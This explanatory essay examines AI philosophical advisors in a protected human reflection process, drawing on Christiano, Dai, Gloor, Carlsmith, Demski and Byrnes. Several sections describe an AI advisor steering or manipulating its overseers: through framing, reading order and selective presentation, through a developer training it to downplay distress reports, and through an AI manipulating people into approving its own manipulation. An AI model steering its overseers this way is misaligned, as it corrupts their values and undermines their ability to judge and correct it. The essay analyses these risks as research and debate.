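# AI philosophical advisors inside a protected human reflection process

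## What a protected reflection process is and why AI would advise it

A protected reflection process gives people time, safety and help to think about hard questions before anyone does something irreversible. Several plans for living with very capable AI depend on one. These plans leave the deepest ethical and philosophical questions to human overseers, the people whose judgement an AI system defers to and serves, and allow AI to help with the thinking.

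Suppose a dozen overseers must set the rules for a data centre that could run a billion digital minds, software systems that may or may not have experiences. The minds would do valuable medical research, but some of them produce what look like reports of distress. Running the centre as planned might be an atrocity if a digital mind's welfare counts as much as a person's, but if it counts for nothing, closing the centre would give up cures to protect programs that feel nothing. The overseers do not know how much it counts, so they ask their AI.

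People already have to consider whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it uses to train its AI model Claude that Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*). Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) includes digital minds, the weighing of welfare across species, infinite ethics and decision theory among the problems that people arguably have to solve, or dissolve, for the future to be close to as good as it could be.

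### Why a corrigible AI passes the question back

The overseers' AI in this scene is corrigible, which means it accepts correction and tries to do what its overseers want, without acting on its own view of what is right. The idea included the advisor's role from early on. In *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) used the word broadly, for an AI that helps him find and fix his mistakes in building it, keeps him informed and in control, and helps him "make better decisions and clarify my preferences".

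Christiano argues for building AI this way because it leaves room for error. An AI that pursues slightly wrong values will tend to build successors with the same wrong values. A corrigible AI may also start with a poor understanding of what its overseers want, but even a rough understanding is enough for it to know that they would like it to have a better one, so its errors should shrink over time. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, and concludes that designers don't need to build an agent that exactly shares humanity's values or philosophical views. Anthropic gives a similar reason in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, where it explains that it puts safety ahead of Claude's ethics mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values may fail.

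Christiano points out that an AI can predict, without a very accurate model of people, that they want a machine to turn off when they press the off button. But people have no settled wish about how much weight to give digital minds. The AI could try to forecast what the overseers would conclude after long thought, but the forecast would depend on whether they thought alone or together, which cases they started from, and how far they trusted intuition. Choosing among these means taking a position in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and which ways of doing it lead to right answers. An AI that made this choice silently would be deciding the question it was supposed to leave to the overseers, so it returns the question to them and offers to help.

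An AI advisor can't hand every question back to humans. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. The data centre case already raises one, because the AI has to judge what would be a fair summary of the dispute before it can help. It can hardly ask the overseers to settle that without first summarising something.

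### Dai's five routes

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, started from the premise that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Dai then listed the ways in which AI could turn out well on that score, supposing everything else about the AI goes well:

1. Before building the AI, people find the answers to all the philosophical questions that matter, and they write those answers into its design.
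2. People solve metaphilosophy, to the point where they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into an AI, which solves the problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI and before space colonisation, and spends thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AIs.
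5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough of those users care about getting philosophy right. The AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have answers, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

Dai began with only the first three. Other people suggested the agreed halt and the corrigible AIs, which made Dai only slightly more optimistic, because competition, coordination failures and the frailty of human judgement make it likely that something goes wrong on any of the five. One reader objected that lists of this kind show only the limits of their writers' imagination. Dai replied that when people keep looking for approaches and every plausible one seems hard, that is some evidence the problem is hard. This is a fair inference, although few people had looked. Another reader doubted that a pretty good future needs so much philosophy. Dai agreed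 that humanity might get lucky in that respect but thought it unwise to count on it.

More recent writing is more hopeful about AI that does philosophy by itself. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that philosophy could go quickly because it needs no contact with the physical world, and that whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy can plausibly be copied. It still predicts that upgraded versions of current models would not automatically solve every philosophical question. If they don't, that leaves the two routes on which humans do the reflecting.

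### The shelter

The agreed halt is called the long reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill described it in a 2018 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to about zero, then build a society that reflects as well as it can and keeps its options open, for perhaps a million years. MacAskill wanted the delay because small moral differences could come to matter enormously. For example, utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences and those who want to produce good experiences would mostly recommend the same things today, but with no technological limits they might build futures that look nothing alike.

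By the time of Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treated the long reflection as one of several proposals for what he calls viatopia. This is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be.

The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* reports a serious objection to the plan of nearly eliminating existential risk first and reflecting afterwards. Critics argue that the first step would require large, irreversible decisions about space, world government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to postpone. MacAskill himself told his interviewer that such an orderly sequence was very unlikely. If the critics are right, overseers will need good advice while the protections for reflection are still only partly in place.

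The route through corrigible AI requires less agreement and more protection. The rest of the world does not stop, so each group of users depends on its AIs to hold off everyone else while it reflects. The AIs build and guard this protection from day to day.

On either route, the overseers need similar protection, whether it takes the form of a treaty, a building or what the researcher Lukas Gloor calls a reflection environment. They need protection from hostile persuasion, because other parties, some with persuasive AIs of their own, would gain if the overseers' values changed. They also need protection from deadlines, or they will decide how much weight to give digital minds using whatever argument is available on the day the centre opens. Competition is a subtler pressure. A group that gives digital minds no weight can run the cheapest workforce in the world, which gives its rivals a strong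 motive to find the same view convincing.

These protections don't guard against an advisor. Aldred distinguishes the ways outsiders might corrupt a reflective process from the ways it might go wrong from within. Isolation helps only against outsiders, and the overseers invited the advisor in. The advisor does its job by changing what they think, using arguments, examples and well-chosen facts, as a hostile persuader would. Isolation may even increase its influence, since people who have shut out rivals and critics have fewer chances to hear that they have gone wrong.

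The overseers could perhaps do without an AI advisor if they had a million years and no enemies. But on the corrigible-AI route, the outside world keeps changing, and much of what they need to know about digital minds will come from AI systems anyway. The AI that screens their messages is also a kind of advisor. To block manipulative messages and let useful ones through, it has to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and Dai expects that an AI could do this only after real progress in metaphilosophy.

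### Four jobs for an advisor

A philosophical advisor is an AI that explains, argues, objects and answers questions inside a protected reflection process, and leaves the decision to the overseers. MacAskill favoured this division of labour in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thought it reckless to tell even a well-controlled AI to "figure out what's right and then do that". He wanted AIs to do moral philosophy and give people arguments, while people kept the judgement of right and wrong or handed it over very gradually.

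"Advice" covers jobs that differ a good deal, and the data centre shows how.

The advisor can tell the overseers how the minds work, how many would run at once, and whether the reports of distress reflect anything inside the system or merely copy human writing. The overseers can check some of these facts with other experts and instruments.

An AI advisor can lay out philosophical positions. Some philosophers hold that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, while others hold that only living organisms can suffer. Philosophers also disagree about whether a thousand identical copies of a mind count a thousand times or once. When the advisor presents these views, it has to decide which ones deserve inclusion and how much space to give each.

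An AI advisor can argue and raise objections. For example, if an overseer says that digital minds can't matter because people can restore them from a backup, the advisor can ask whether a person with a backup would stop mattering. The advisor needs philosophical competence to do this well, because a bad objection that is well put can influence a conversation as much as a good one. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method and no outside check.

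An AI advisor can also recommend a policy, for example that each digital mind count as a tenth of a person, with the figure reviewed in fifty years. If the overseers routinely adopt its recommendations, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

The risk of these jobs doesn't rise steadily from supplying facts to making recommendations. Overseers can recognize a recommendation and discount it, but they have no such check when the advisor leaves a position off its list. MacAskill also imagined AIs creating new moral experiences for people to learn from, perhaps a sense of what it is like to be a digital mind, and the risk of that job is even harder to rank.

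### Steering

An advisor steers the overseers when it changes their conclusion through choices they would not accept as reasons. Suppose it describes the project as "a billion individuals" on Monday and "one program, run a billion times" on Tuesday. Both descriptions could be accurate, but if the overseers would vote differently on the two days and would be embarrassed to give the wording as their reason, the advisor has steered them. The size of the shift is little evidence of steering. If the advisor told them that the reports of distress vanish when engineers change one line of code that has nothing to do with the minds' other states, the vote might shift much further, but this would not be steering, because the overseers would readily cite that fact as a reason.

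The definition sets a goal but doesn't make it easy to reach. Even formal work relies on judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviewed the proposals for distinguishing counsel from manipulation and found none that served his purpose.

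One proposal penalises an AI for any difference between what a person wants after talking to it and what they would have wanted had it done nothing. Max Harms, who proposed this as a stopgap, conceded that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes adds that plain true facts change what people want. Another proposal defines manipulation as pushing a person away from their idealised values, meaning what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions. Byrnes thinks this worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI towards it. The overseers face a further difficulty because they convened to discover what their idealised values are. A third proposal is to build an AI that doesn't care what its listener ends up wanting. Byrnes rejects this because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice confusion and plan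 how to clear it up, and because people's beliefs are hard to separate from their desires.

Byrnes's pessimism is mostly about finding a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI. Overseers need much less precision to test for steering by going back over a transcript and asking "would we give that as a reason?" But an advisor that is good enough at its job could bring them to accept almost anything as a reason. Abram Demski (2025) sees the same weakness in endorsement. *Legitimate Deliberation* defines endorsement roughly like this: Alice endorses Bob on question X if, on learning that Bob gives X probability p, she would expect to adopt p herself, or P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p. If an AI learned to predict what people endorse and then searched for whatever scored highest, Demski suspects the result would exploit some weak spot in people's sense of what to trust.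 He therefore uses a separate word, legitimacy, for the reasoning people *should* endorse.

Steering may be deliberate or unintended. In deliberate manipulation, the advisor, or whoever controls it, chooses words and arguments to lead people to a particular conclusion. A company that hoped to sell digital labour might train the overseers' advisor to play down reports of distress. Unintended influence can arise because the advisor learned from texts that mostly take one side, always presents the biological view first, or softens an objection because people liked softer objections during its training. Dai makes the same distinction for value corruption, a change in people's values that they would reject if they saw how it came about, and argues that the route through corrigible AI needs a solution to both kinds. Dai also points out that a careful AI has no obvious way to avoid the risk, because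 in a fast-moving world it would have many things to ask its overseers, and the questions themselves could corrupt the overseers' values.

Demski considers a case that fits neither description well, an AI that fully trusts whatever feedback its overseers will give it later. The AI looks obedient because it acts now on the corrections it expects to receive. But if it can influence those corrections, it may manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, even though its only goal is to agree with them. Demski proposes instead an AI that trusts later feedback only to the extent that it judges people reached it legitimately, which again requires the AI to recognize manipulation.

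Deliberate and accidental steering have to be detected differently. Deliberate manipulation leaves evidence, such as a plan in the advisor's reasoning or an instruction from its owner. An advisor that steers by accident can answer every question about its motives honestly and still determine how the vote goes. Detecting that would require comparing the votes of overseers who had different advisors, or who had the same advisor but heard its advice worded differently.

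Whether to include an AI advisor in the process at all therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether overseers can recognise a philosophically competent advisor when no later event will show them that its view of digital minds was mistaken. Dai asked the AI researcher Rohin Shah how anyone would know whether an AI was helping with philosophy or pushing people "off the rails". The second is whether overseers can separate the advisor's influence from its help, given that the same sentence may supply both.

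## Thought experiments about reflecting with an AI advisor

A thought experiment lets us study an advisor's influence with most other dangers removed. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor (2022) imagined an almost ideal place to think about ethics and looked for what could still go wrong there.

Gloor's "favorite thinking environment" is somewhere secluded and comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake in the forest. The outside world is on pause, so the person living there has no rivals and no deadline. They have a well-meaning superintelligent AI advisor that knows the various schools of philosophy and tries to give advice that favours no particular moral view.

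The advisor answers questions and helps the person run experiments on simulated copies of themselves. For example, someone who read the philosopher Peter Singer first and an online forum about rationality later can give a younger copy the same material in the opposite order and see what the copy comes to value. Other copies can grow up in a poorer family, feel emotions that no human has felt, or think with enhanced minds, and then write up what they learned. The person can also talk to simulated historical figures and study how other people's reflection ended. If a lesson is too hard to put into words, the person may let one of the copies make the final choice. Whoever makes that choice then gives the advisor a precise statement of values, such as a mathematical utility function. Gloor counts these as the person's idealised values.

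Gloor separates the reflection environment, meaning the options a person has, from the reflection strategy, meaning how the person uses them. In the mansion, the person chooses almost all of the strategy, including what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop. Other environments leave the person much less to choose. For example, the advisor could write a tree of yes-or-no questions and infer a type of values from the answers, like a personality quiz. Its designers could prevent it from producing fanatical results, but Gloor expects that many people would refuse it because they would understand and control too little. Other people could inspect all the quiz questions in advance as a safeguard against steering, which would be impossible with centuries of conversation.

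Reflection strategies range from conservative, where people guard convictions they already hold, to open-minded, where they try to learn as much as possible before forming any. Gloor thinks that neither extreme suits most people, and that even open-minded reflection has to become more conservative towards the end or it will never produce an answer. An open-minded person also has more unsettled views for the advisor to influence. Gloor accepts this as a good reason to settle some views beforehand, if those views matter a great deal and the person doubts they can resist unwanted drift.

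In a comment on Gloor's essay, Wei Dai objected that people are too confused about matters such as consciousness to form moral convictions safely. Dai also couldn't see what would stop a later persuasive argument from overturning a conviction, short of tampering with one's own mind. Gloor replied that a conviction is only strong confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people can already settle some questions, such as how much to live for others. But Gloor agreed that people should wait to form convictions about consciousness. The data centre overseers' question depends on which systems are conscious, so they can't protect themselves by arriving with their minds made up.

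### Judgement calls and pitfalls

Some of the difficulties in the mansion are what Gloor calls judgement calls, choices the person has to make that may change the conclusions they reach. One is whether to have company. Years alone could make the person lonely and bored, but companions can make the person want to impress them, or sympathize with their values out of love. The person might come to feel the same way about an advisor that is their only company for decades.

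The loss of competition is harder to judge. Gloor adopts Dai's point that human discussion is tied to competition for resources and status. People might think more carefully without this competition, but it may also keep them from adopting values they could not live by, and their views might become more extreme without it. For example, overseers who never have to pay for anything might find it easy to give every program the moral weight of a person. The pause in the outside world has a similar effect, because many people build their moral outlook around some urgent wrong and nothing is urgent in the mansion.

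The advisor's wording also requires judgement calls. Gloor points out that even an AI designed to give neutral advice has free parameters in its reasoning, which affect how it guides people and phrases its advice. It has to call the data centre's programs "minds", "systems" or something else, and the overseers will hear that word thousands of times.

Gloor separately lists pitfalls that people could avoid in theory but might not avoid in practice. One is losing one's bearings. With so many options and so much time, a person might break down, or lock in some set of values just to be done reflecting. Someone who asks for a simulation to learn about pleasure might spend centuries in it and forget why they came.

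Another pitfall is the unfairly persuasive argument. If a person asks the advisor for arguments that convince many people, its search may turn up some that exploit the design of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being won over to a moral theory about sweets. The advisor need not intend any harm, since it only did the search the person asked for. Gloor also warns of subtle pressure from assistants that mistakenly think they know people's values better than the people do.

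A thought experiment can show that these failures are possible even without enemies or deadlines, but not how common they would be, since nobody has lived in such a place. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes sheltering human deliberation from competitive pressure. In the comments, Dai put the chance that people's deliberation goes badly wrong at "easily >50%". Christiano guessed about 10% for failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and a further 10% for harder ones. They were imagining much the same conditions, and neither had measurements to base an estimate on.

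### Why the advisor can't be fully neutral

Gloor concedes that the mansion's advisor can be value-neutral only as far as possible. Nobody can do philosophy without a method, so the advisor must start with some metaphilosophical commitments, or views about how to do philosophy well.

Suppose an overseer asks an AI advisor for the five most important considerations about digital minds. The advisor needs some standard of importance to choose them. If it relies on strong reactions to particular cases, it may start with the case of a program that begs its operator not to delete it. If it relies on simple general principles, it may start with the claim that two minds that work alike deserve equal treatment. Both lists can be honest and accurate, but they make different conclusions easier to reach. Even an advisor that tries to be neutral between conclusions has to use some method, and its method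 will tend to favour some of them.

If the advisor tried to present everything, it would still have to choose an order, and the overseers would lose patience long before the end, even if they had unlimited time.

This argument rules out complete neutrality, but the remaining influence could be large or small. If an advisor states its method, the overseers can try to correct for that method's influence on its advice. In Robert Wiblin's interview about AI character, MacAskill favours a limited neutrality, in which AIs have prosocial drives but don't promote a particular moral view, and developers could train them to help users reflect on their values. Prosocial drives have a moral slant too, since an advisor that cares about others would probably take reports of distress more seriously than one that doesn't, but few people would object to that kind of slant.

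### How the reading order can decide the result

Gloor includes order effects among the judgement calls, and suggests a model in which people grow more attached to their principles each time their views settle into a consistent whole. A small example shows how much power this could give an advisor. Suppose an overseer is going to read three pages about the data centre:

- A: A machine that works like a suffering brain suffers too.
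- B: Some of the digital minds work much like a suffering brain.
- C: Only living organisms can suffer.

A and C contradict each other, but B is consistent with either. An overseer who accepts A and B will conclude that some of the minds suffer, while one who accepts B and C will conclude that none do.

Suppose first that the overseer accepts each page unless it contradicts something they have already accepted. In three of the six possible orders, A comes before C, so the overseer accepts A and rejects C; in the other three, they accept C and reject A. The advisor can therefore decide whether the overseer finds suffering in the data centre by choosing the order, without leaving out a page or changing a word. Rereading the pages won't help, because the overseer still accepts whichever of A and C they read first and will reject the other again.

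This overseer is unusually stubborn, so suppose that when a new page conflicts with an old one, another overseer keeps whichever is stronger at that moment. Page A starts with a strength of 10 and page C with 13. After each page, the overseer's views settle, and everything they hold gains 2 in strength.

| Reading order | Stubborn overseer keeps | Comparing overseer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
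| A, C, B | A | C |
| B, A, C | A | C |
| B, C, A | C | C |
| C, A, B | C | C |
| C, B, A | C | C |

C now wins in five of the six orders. It loses only in the order A, B, C, where A has risen from 10 to 14 by the time C arrives with 13. A random order would usually favour the stronger page, but an advisor could still make C lose by choosing A, B, C. It could plausibly defend that choice, since many teachers would use the same order.

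The advisor has steered the overseers in either version, since none of them would give having read one page first as a reason for a verdict on a billion minds. The advisor still has to present the pages in some order. A random order would stop it from choosing the outcome, but the outcome would then depend on luck.

Copies of the overseer in the mansion could read the pages in different orders, which would be a partial remedy. With stubborn copies, three would come back with A and three with C, so the overseer would learn that the order mattered but not which copies to believe. Even ten pages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so somebody, probably the advisor, would have to choose which ones to try.

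The example proves that a complete and honest reading list can still determine the outcome. People may not reason by either of these rules, but psychologists have measured order effects in real moral judgements.

### Carlsmith on idealised values

Comparing the result of a reading order with what the overseers would conclude under the best conditions may not reveal whether the order was bad. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that such idealised values can't provide a privileged standard. Its target is the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some ideal process of reflection. On this view, the output of the process is what makes an answer right, so there is no independent truth about value that could be used to choose between two processes.

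Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose the process and finds problems with each. One is the seemingly neutral option of giving the person full information, but facts don't tell people how to settle a conflict between two things they value, and the order in which they learn the facts may matter. Another is to follow the person's present opinions about how to reflect, but people are often torn about that, and those opinions could then never be corrected. The last is to ask which process the person's idealised self would choose. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect. This test is also too easy to pass, because a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

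Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on them too, and the question is whether their ideal reflection should include reading it. The book looks like brainwashing to the altruist now, but after reading it they would say that it had opened their eyes. An AI advisor with access to every book in the world would face such choices all the time. It could not settle them by asking the reader's idealised self, because whether that self has read the novel is the point in dispute.

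Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers but must still decide how far to follow them. A summary of the essay puts it as "You have to actively create yourself." Gloor agrees, and expects many people to feel unsure of their moral reasoning even in the best possible conditions, because no correct answers would suddenly appear to them.

Neither of them thinks that every conclusion is acceptable. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to spend everything they had on eating bricks, so doing this would be a mistake by his own standards. Different ways of reflecting may also mostly lead to the same conclusions. On this argument, idealised values can rule out some conclusions, though several others may remain.

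### Steering with and without a right answer

If reflection can end in several defensible places, we can't define manipulation as pushing people away from their idealised values, which was one of the proposals Byrnes reviewed. Suppose the overseer could reach either view A or view C by reflecting well. An advisor that picks the order A, B, C hasn't pushed the overseer away from their idealised values, because C was no more theirs than A was. But it has made a choice that the overseer should have made. The test of acceptable reasons still catches this, because it applies to how the overseer reached a conclusion and doesn't require a right answer for comparison.

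That test is unreliable for Carlsmith's novel, however, because the novel itself may lead overseers who read it to accept its influence. It seems safer to ask them, before the advisor can influence them, which kinds of influence they would accept. They might agree, for example, to hear any argument they can check, but no story chosen because it changes people's minds. They can't consent in advance to arguments that nobody has thought of yet, so they will sometimes have to judge an influence while it is affecting them.

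If moral realism is true, some moral answers are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, so at least one of the two overseers who ended up with A and C has made a mistake. The order effect is then an error, and overseers would want to remove it even if the order was accidental. They could also say in principle whether an advisor had led them towards the truth or away from it. An advisor that used a trick to bring them to the truth would still have steered them. They would have less to regret, but they would hold the right view for a bad reason, and another trick might change their minds again.

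If realism were true, the overseers still would not know which way they had been moved, but they might have some evidence. Gloor argues that the kind of realism that matters in practice implies that philosophically sophisticated people would come to agree after ideal reflection. Gloor expects that they would not, and compares "doing good impartially" to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train to develop different bodies, and neither has misunderstood fitness. It seems to Gloor that thoughtful people will keep choosing different answers to questions in population ethics, such as whether it is good to create happy people.

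The mansion's copies are a poor test of this prediction because they all have the same advisor. If the advisor gives every copy the pages in the order A, B, C, every copy in the example will end with A, and the overseers will see perfect agreement about digital minds. Agreement is good evidence of a moral truth only if the people who agree had different advisors, or at least heard the arguments in different orders and from different starting points. Disagreement is also weak evidence, because some copies may have reasoned badly.

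### Indirect normativity and HCH

Gloor also mentions two reflection procedures with more exact specifications, both by Christiano. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave an AI a goal by specifying a process of reflection, without specifying any values. The process takes a software emulation of a human, puts it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources, and adopts whatever values it eventually decides on. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea as a formula, in which w is a possible world:

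U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

A powerful AI would then take the action a that maximizes the expected value E[U(w) | do(a)]. It can do this without running the reflection, by acting on its best estimate of the reflection's outcome. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

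A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which concerns a rival design, preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they are playing. That worry also applies to indirect normativity, because its designers must choose whom to emulate and what surroundings to provide.

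Indirect normativity also makes an advisor's mistakes harder to correct. An overseer in the mansion can become suspicious of the advisor halfway through and change the rules, but under indirect normativity, any help the emulated person receives is part of the definition of what is good. If that help includes a slanted reading list, the AI will treat the slanted result as correct, and its goal gives it no reason to object.

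HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", replaces the superintelligent advisor with copies of the overseer, who can consult more copies. The overseer answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question they ask it exactly as they would if they had the machine too. An overseer deciding how much digital minds should count might ask one copy how to tell distress from an imitation of it, ask another whether a backup makes deletion harmless, and then combine their answers. The process ends if the copies keep breaking questions into smaller ones. If they don't, the definition may not determine a single answer, and one of the answers it allows could be a message so persuasive that every copy who receives it passes it on.

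In HCH every adviser is a copy of the overseer, with the same philosophical method and values, so no outsider brings in a different method. But the overseer still has to divide up the question, and the division frames it for all the copies below. If the overseer has never considered that a digital mind might suffer without reporting it, the copies won't have considered it at the start either.

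## The argument that philosophical competence cannot yet be recognised

Overseers who worry about being steered would want an advisor that is good at philosophy and applies its skill honestly. Wei Dai argues that nobody yet knows how to tell whether they have one. Dai made the case in pieces, over several posts and comments. Put together, it runs:

1. Philosophy lacks the ground truth that experiments give science, so nobody can check a philosophical answer against an outcome.
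2. Nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, in the cases where it is.
3. To find out whether a reasoner is reliable, people must either check its answers or understand why its method works.
4. Therefore nobody can yet distinguish an AI advisor that helps with philosophy from one that leads people astray.

Dai doesn't spell out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

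The first premise comes from Dai's comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Developers can push machine learning much harder in technology than in philosophy, because experiments, real-world results and, to some extent, simulations keep technology from going far wrong even when data are sparse. If an AI designs a bridge badly, the bridge's collapse reveals the mistake. But if overseers decide that a digital mind counts for a tenth of a person when it should count for a whole one, the data centre's operation won't reveal the error, because it will run as smoothly as before.

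Mathematics has no experiments either, but it has proofs. As Dai put it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), a proof can settle any mathematical debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing flaws, while there may be no number of rounds that settles every philosophical one. Dai compares philosophy to a general Turing machine, an idealised computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops. A general Turing machine can go on for ever and may edit what it has already printed. If a(t) is the answer on its tape at step t, the machine solves the problem as long as there is some step T for which

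a(t) = a(T) for every t ≥ T, and a(T) is correct.

Someone watching the tape cannot know whether T has passed. If overseers have agreed for a century that digital minds count fully, they may never revise that verdict, or the next argument may overturn it.

Dai supports the second premise by comparing philosophy with other fields. Mathematicians have axiomatic set theory, and people who study scientific inference have Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting data that favours the simplest programs able to produce them. Neither is complete, but Dai sees nothing close to them for philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson doubts that philosophy is so special. Williamson considers it a science, though not a natural one, and thinks its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. Even if that is right, the overseers still lack feedback,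 because an AI could come to believe that software cannot suffer and go on working perfectly well, whereas believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon make it fail at its work.

### White boxes and black boxes

If people understood philosophical method, they could check an advisor's reasoning without checking its answers. Dai had set out an early version of the first three of the five routes in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Designers who programmed in their own solutions would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might ever meet. The alternatives leave the philosophy to be done later:

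- **White-box metaphilosophical AI.** The designers understand what doing philosophy consists of, well enough to write it down as an algorithm.
- **Black-box metaphilosophical AI.** The AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve the problems, and its designers don't need to understand how those minds do it.

Dai objects to black boxes in general because people can't easily test or debug something they don't understand. In some designs, including Christiano's indirect normativity, the AI also has to become extremely powerful before it can run the emulated philosophers. Nobody can therefore safely test the whole arrangement, and the AI might cause a disaster before it has any philosophical answers to guide it. A reader objected that the box holds only people, whom researchers could study once brain emulation existed, and that researchers could separately test whether the AI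 correctly carries out simpler programs they understand. Dai replied that brain-inspired AI or crude emulations would probably arrive before faithful emulations, so designers who waited for them would be too late.

Dai thought the white box approach might be the most promising. Few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability, but there was no visible progress either. In a later comment under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai said success would mean that people understand what they are doing, or should be doing, in philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science. The question was still open in June 2026, when Forethought published an interview with Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI's answers about the long-run future.

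### Copying philosophers by machine learning

An advisor trained on human writing is closer to a black box. Its developers hope it has learned to do whatever good philosophers do, without knowing what that is. To explain why it might not have learned this, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. Philosophers (A) propose ideas, arguments and objections, (B) evaluate the ones they have, and (C) change in response, in ways that affect what they later propose and how they evaluate it. Dai calls what changes in (C) a hidden state, because nobody else can see it.

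Developers might be able to train a good imitation of B and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai accepts that this could turn out well. But without a deeper understanding of philosophy, nobody could be confident that leaving out A and C is harmless, especially over a long period. There are too few examples to learn A from, and philosophers publish their arguments but not how those arguments changed them.

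The three pages about the data centre show how a hidden state can make an imitator's predictions wrong. Of two overseers who keep whichever page is stronger, one has read A and then B, and the other B and then A. Both now say that they accept A and B, but A has a strength of 14 for the first overseer and 12 for the second. When they read C, which has a strength of 13, the first rejects it and the second accepts it and gives up A. A model trained only on what the two overseers say they believe can't tell them apart, so it predicts the same reaction from both and is wrong about one of them.

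Recording the reading order would solve the problem in this example, but for a real philosopher the record would have to include decades of conversations, teachers and half-remembered books. The example shows only that a copy can depart from the original, not that it would reason worse, since much of the original's hidden state may be accidental. Dai objects that people who don't understand the original have no good way to tell whether the copy is close enough.

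One reader of the post suggested a practical test. Researchers could build a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and check them against one another and against human reasoning kept out of their training. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model's answers were acceptable and not disastrous in the judgment of the others. Dai replied that testers would easily miss errors they didn't know to look for, and that the models might fail on entire classes of unnoticed problems. For example, a philosopher testing such a model in 1800 would hardly have thought to include a case about a billion copies of one mind. Models trained on the same texts might also agree because they learned the same mistakes.

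### The exchange between Dai and Shah

The fullest debate about whether overseers could manage anyway took place in 2019, in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. In a draft opinion of the post for a newsletter, Rohin Shah called the problem real and neglected, but he was most optimistic about the route through corrigible AI, which might "just work" if enough overseers cared about getting philosophy right.

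Dai answered that caring about philosophy would not be enough, because Dai had seen no plausible protection against deliberate or accidental value corruption that didn't require solving hard philosophical problems first. Shah agreed that corrigible AI and good overseers do not clearly prevent deliberate corruption, but saw this mainly as an incentive problem for policy to address. Shah worried less about accidental corruption, reasoning that overseers who care about philosophy will think about the danger, and that if they are cautious and make this clear to a corrigible AI, it will be cautious too.

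Dai replied that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. If companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to serve users who may not be cautious at all. If the AIs answer to a few overseers or to their own companies, the people in control gain enormous power, which is itself corrupting. Shah accepted that this was a problem but thought the overseers could work out how to be cautious with the AI's help. For example, they and the AI could develop a theory of value corruption, while the AI held back any question that might do damage until the theory was ready. The AI would need some idea of which questions were dangerous before it had the theory, although it could begin by holding back too many.

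Shah then asked whether the same arguments also ruled out Dai's preferred routes. Dai thought they didn't, because an AI that understood metaphilosophy, or one that took its goals from idealised humans, might later reverse any damage to its users' values. Shah asked why, in that case, the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't work on metaphilosophy together, since the work should only be easier once they had the AI.

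Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. Waiting is also risky, because any corruption that happens before people switch to a better design will probably be permanent.

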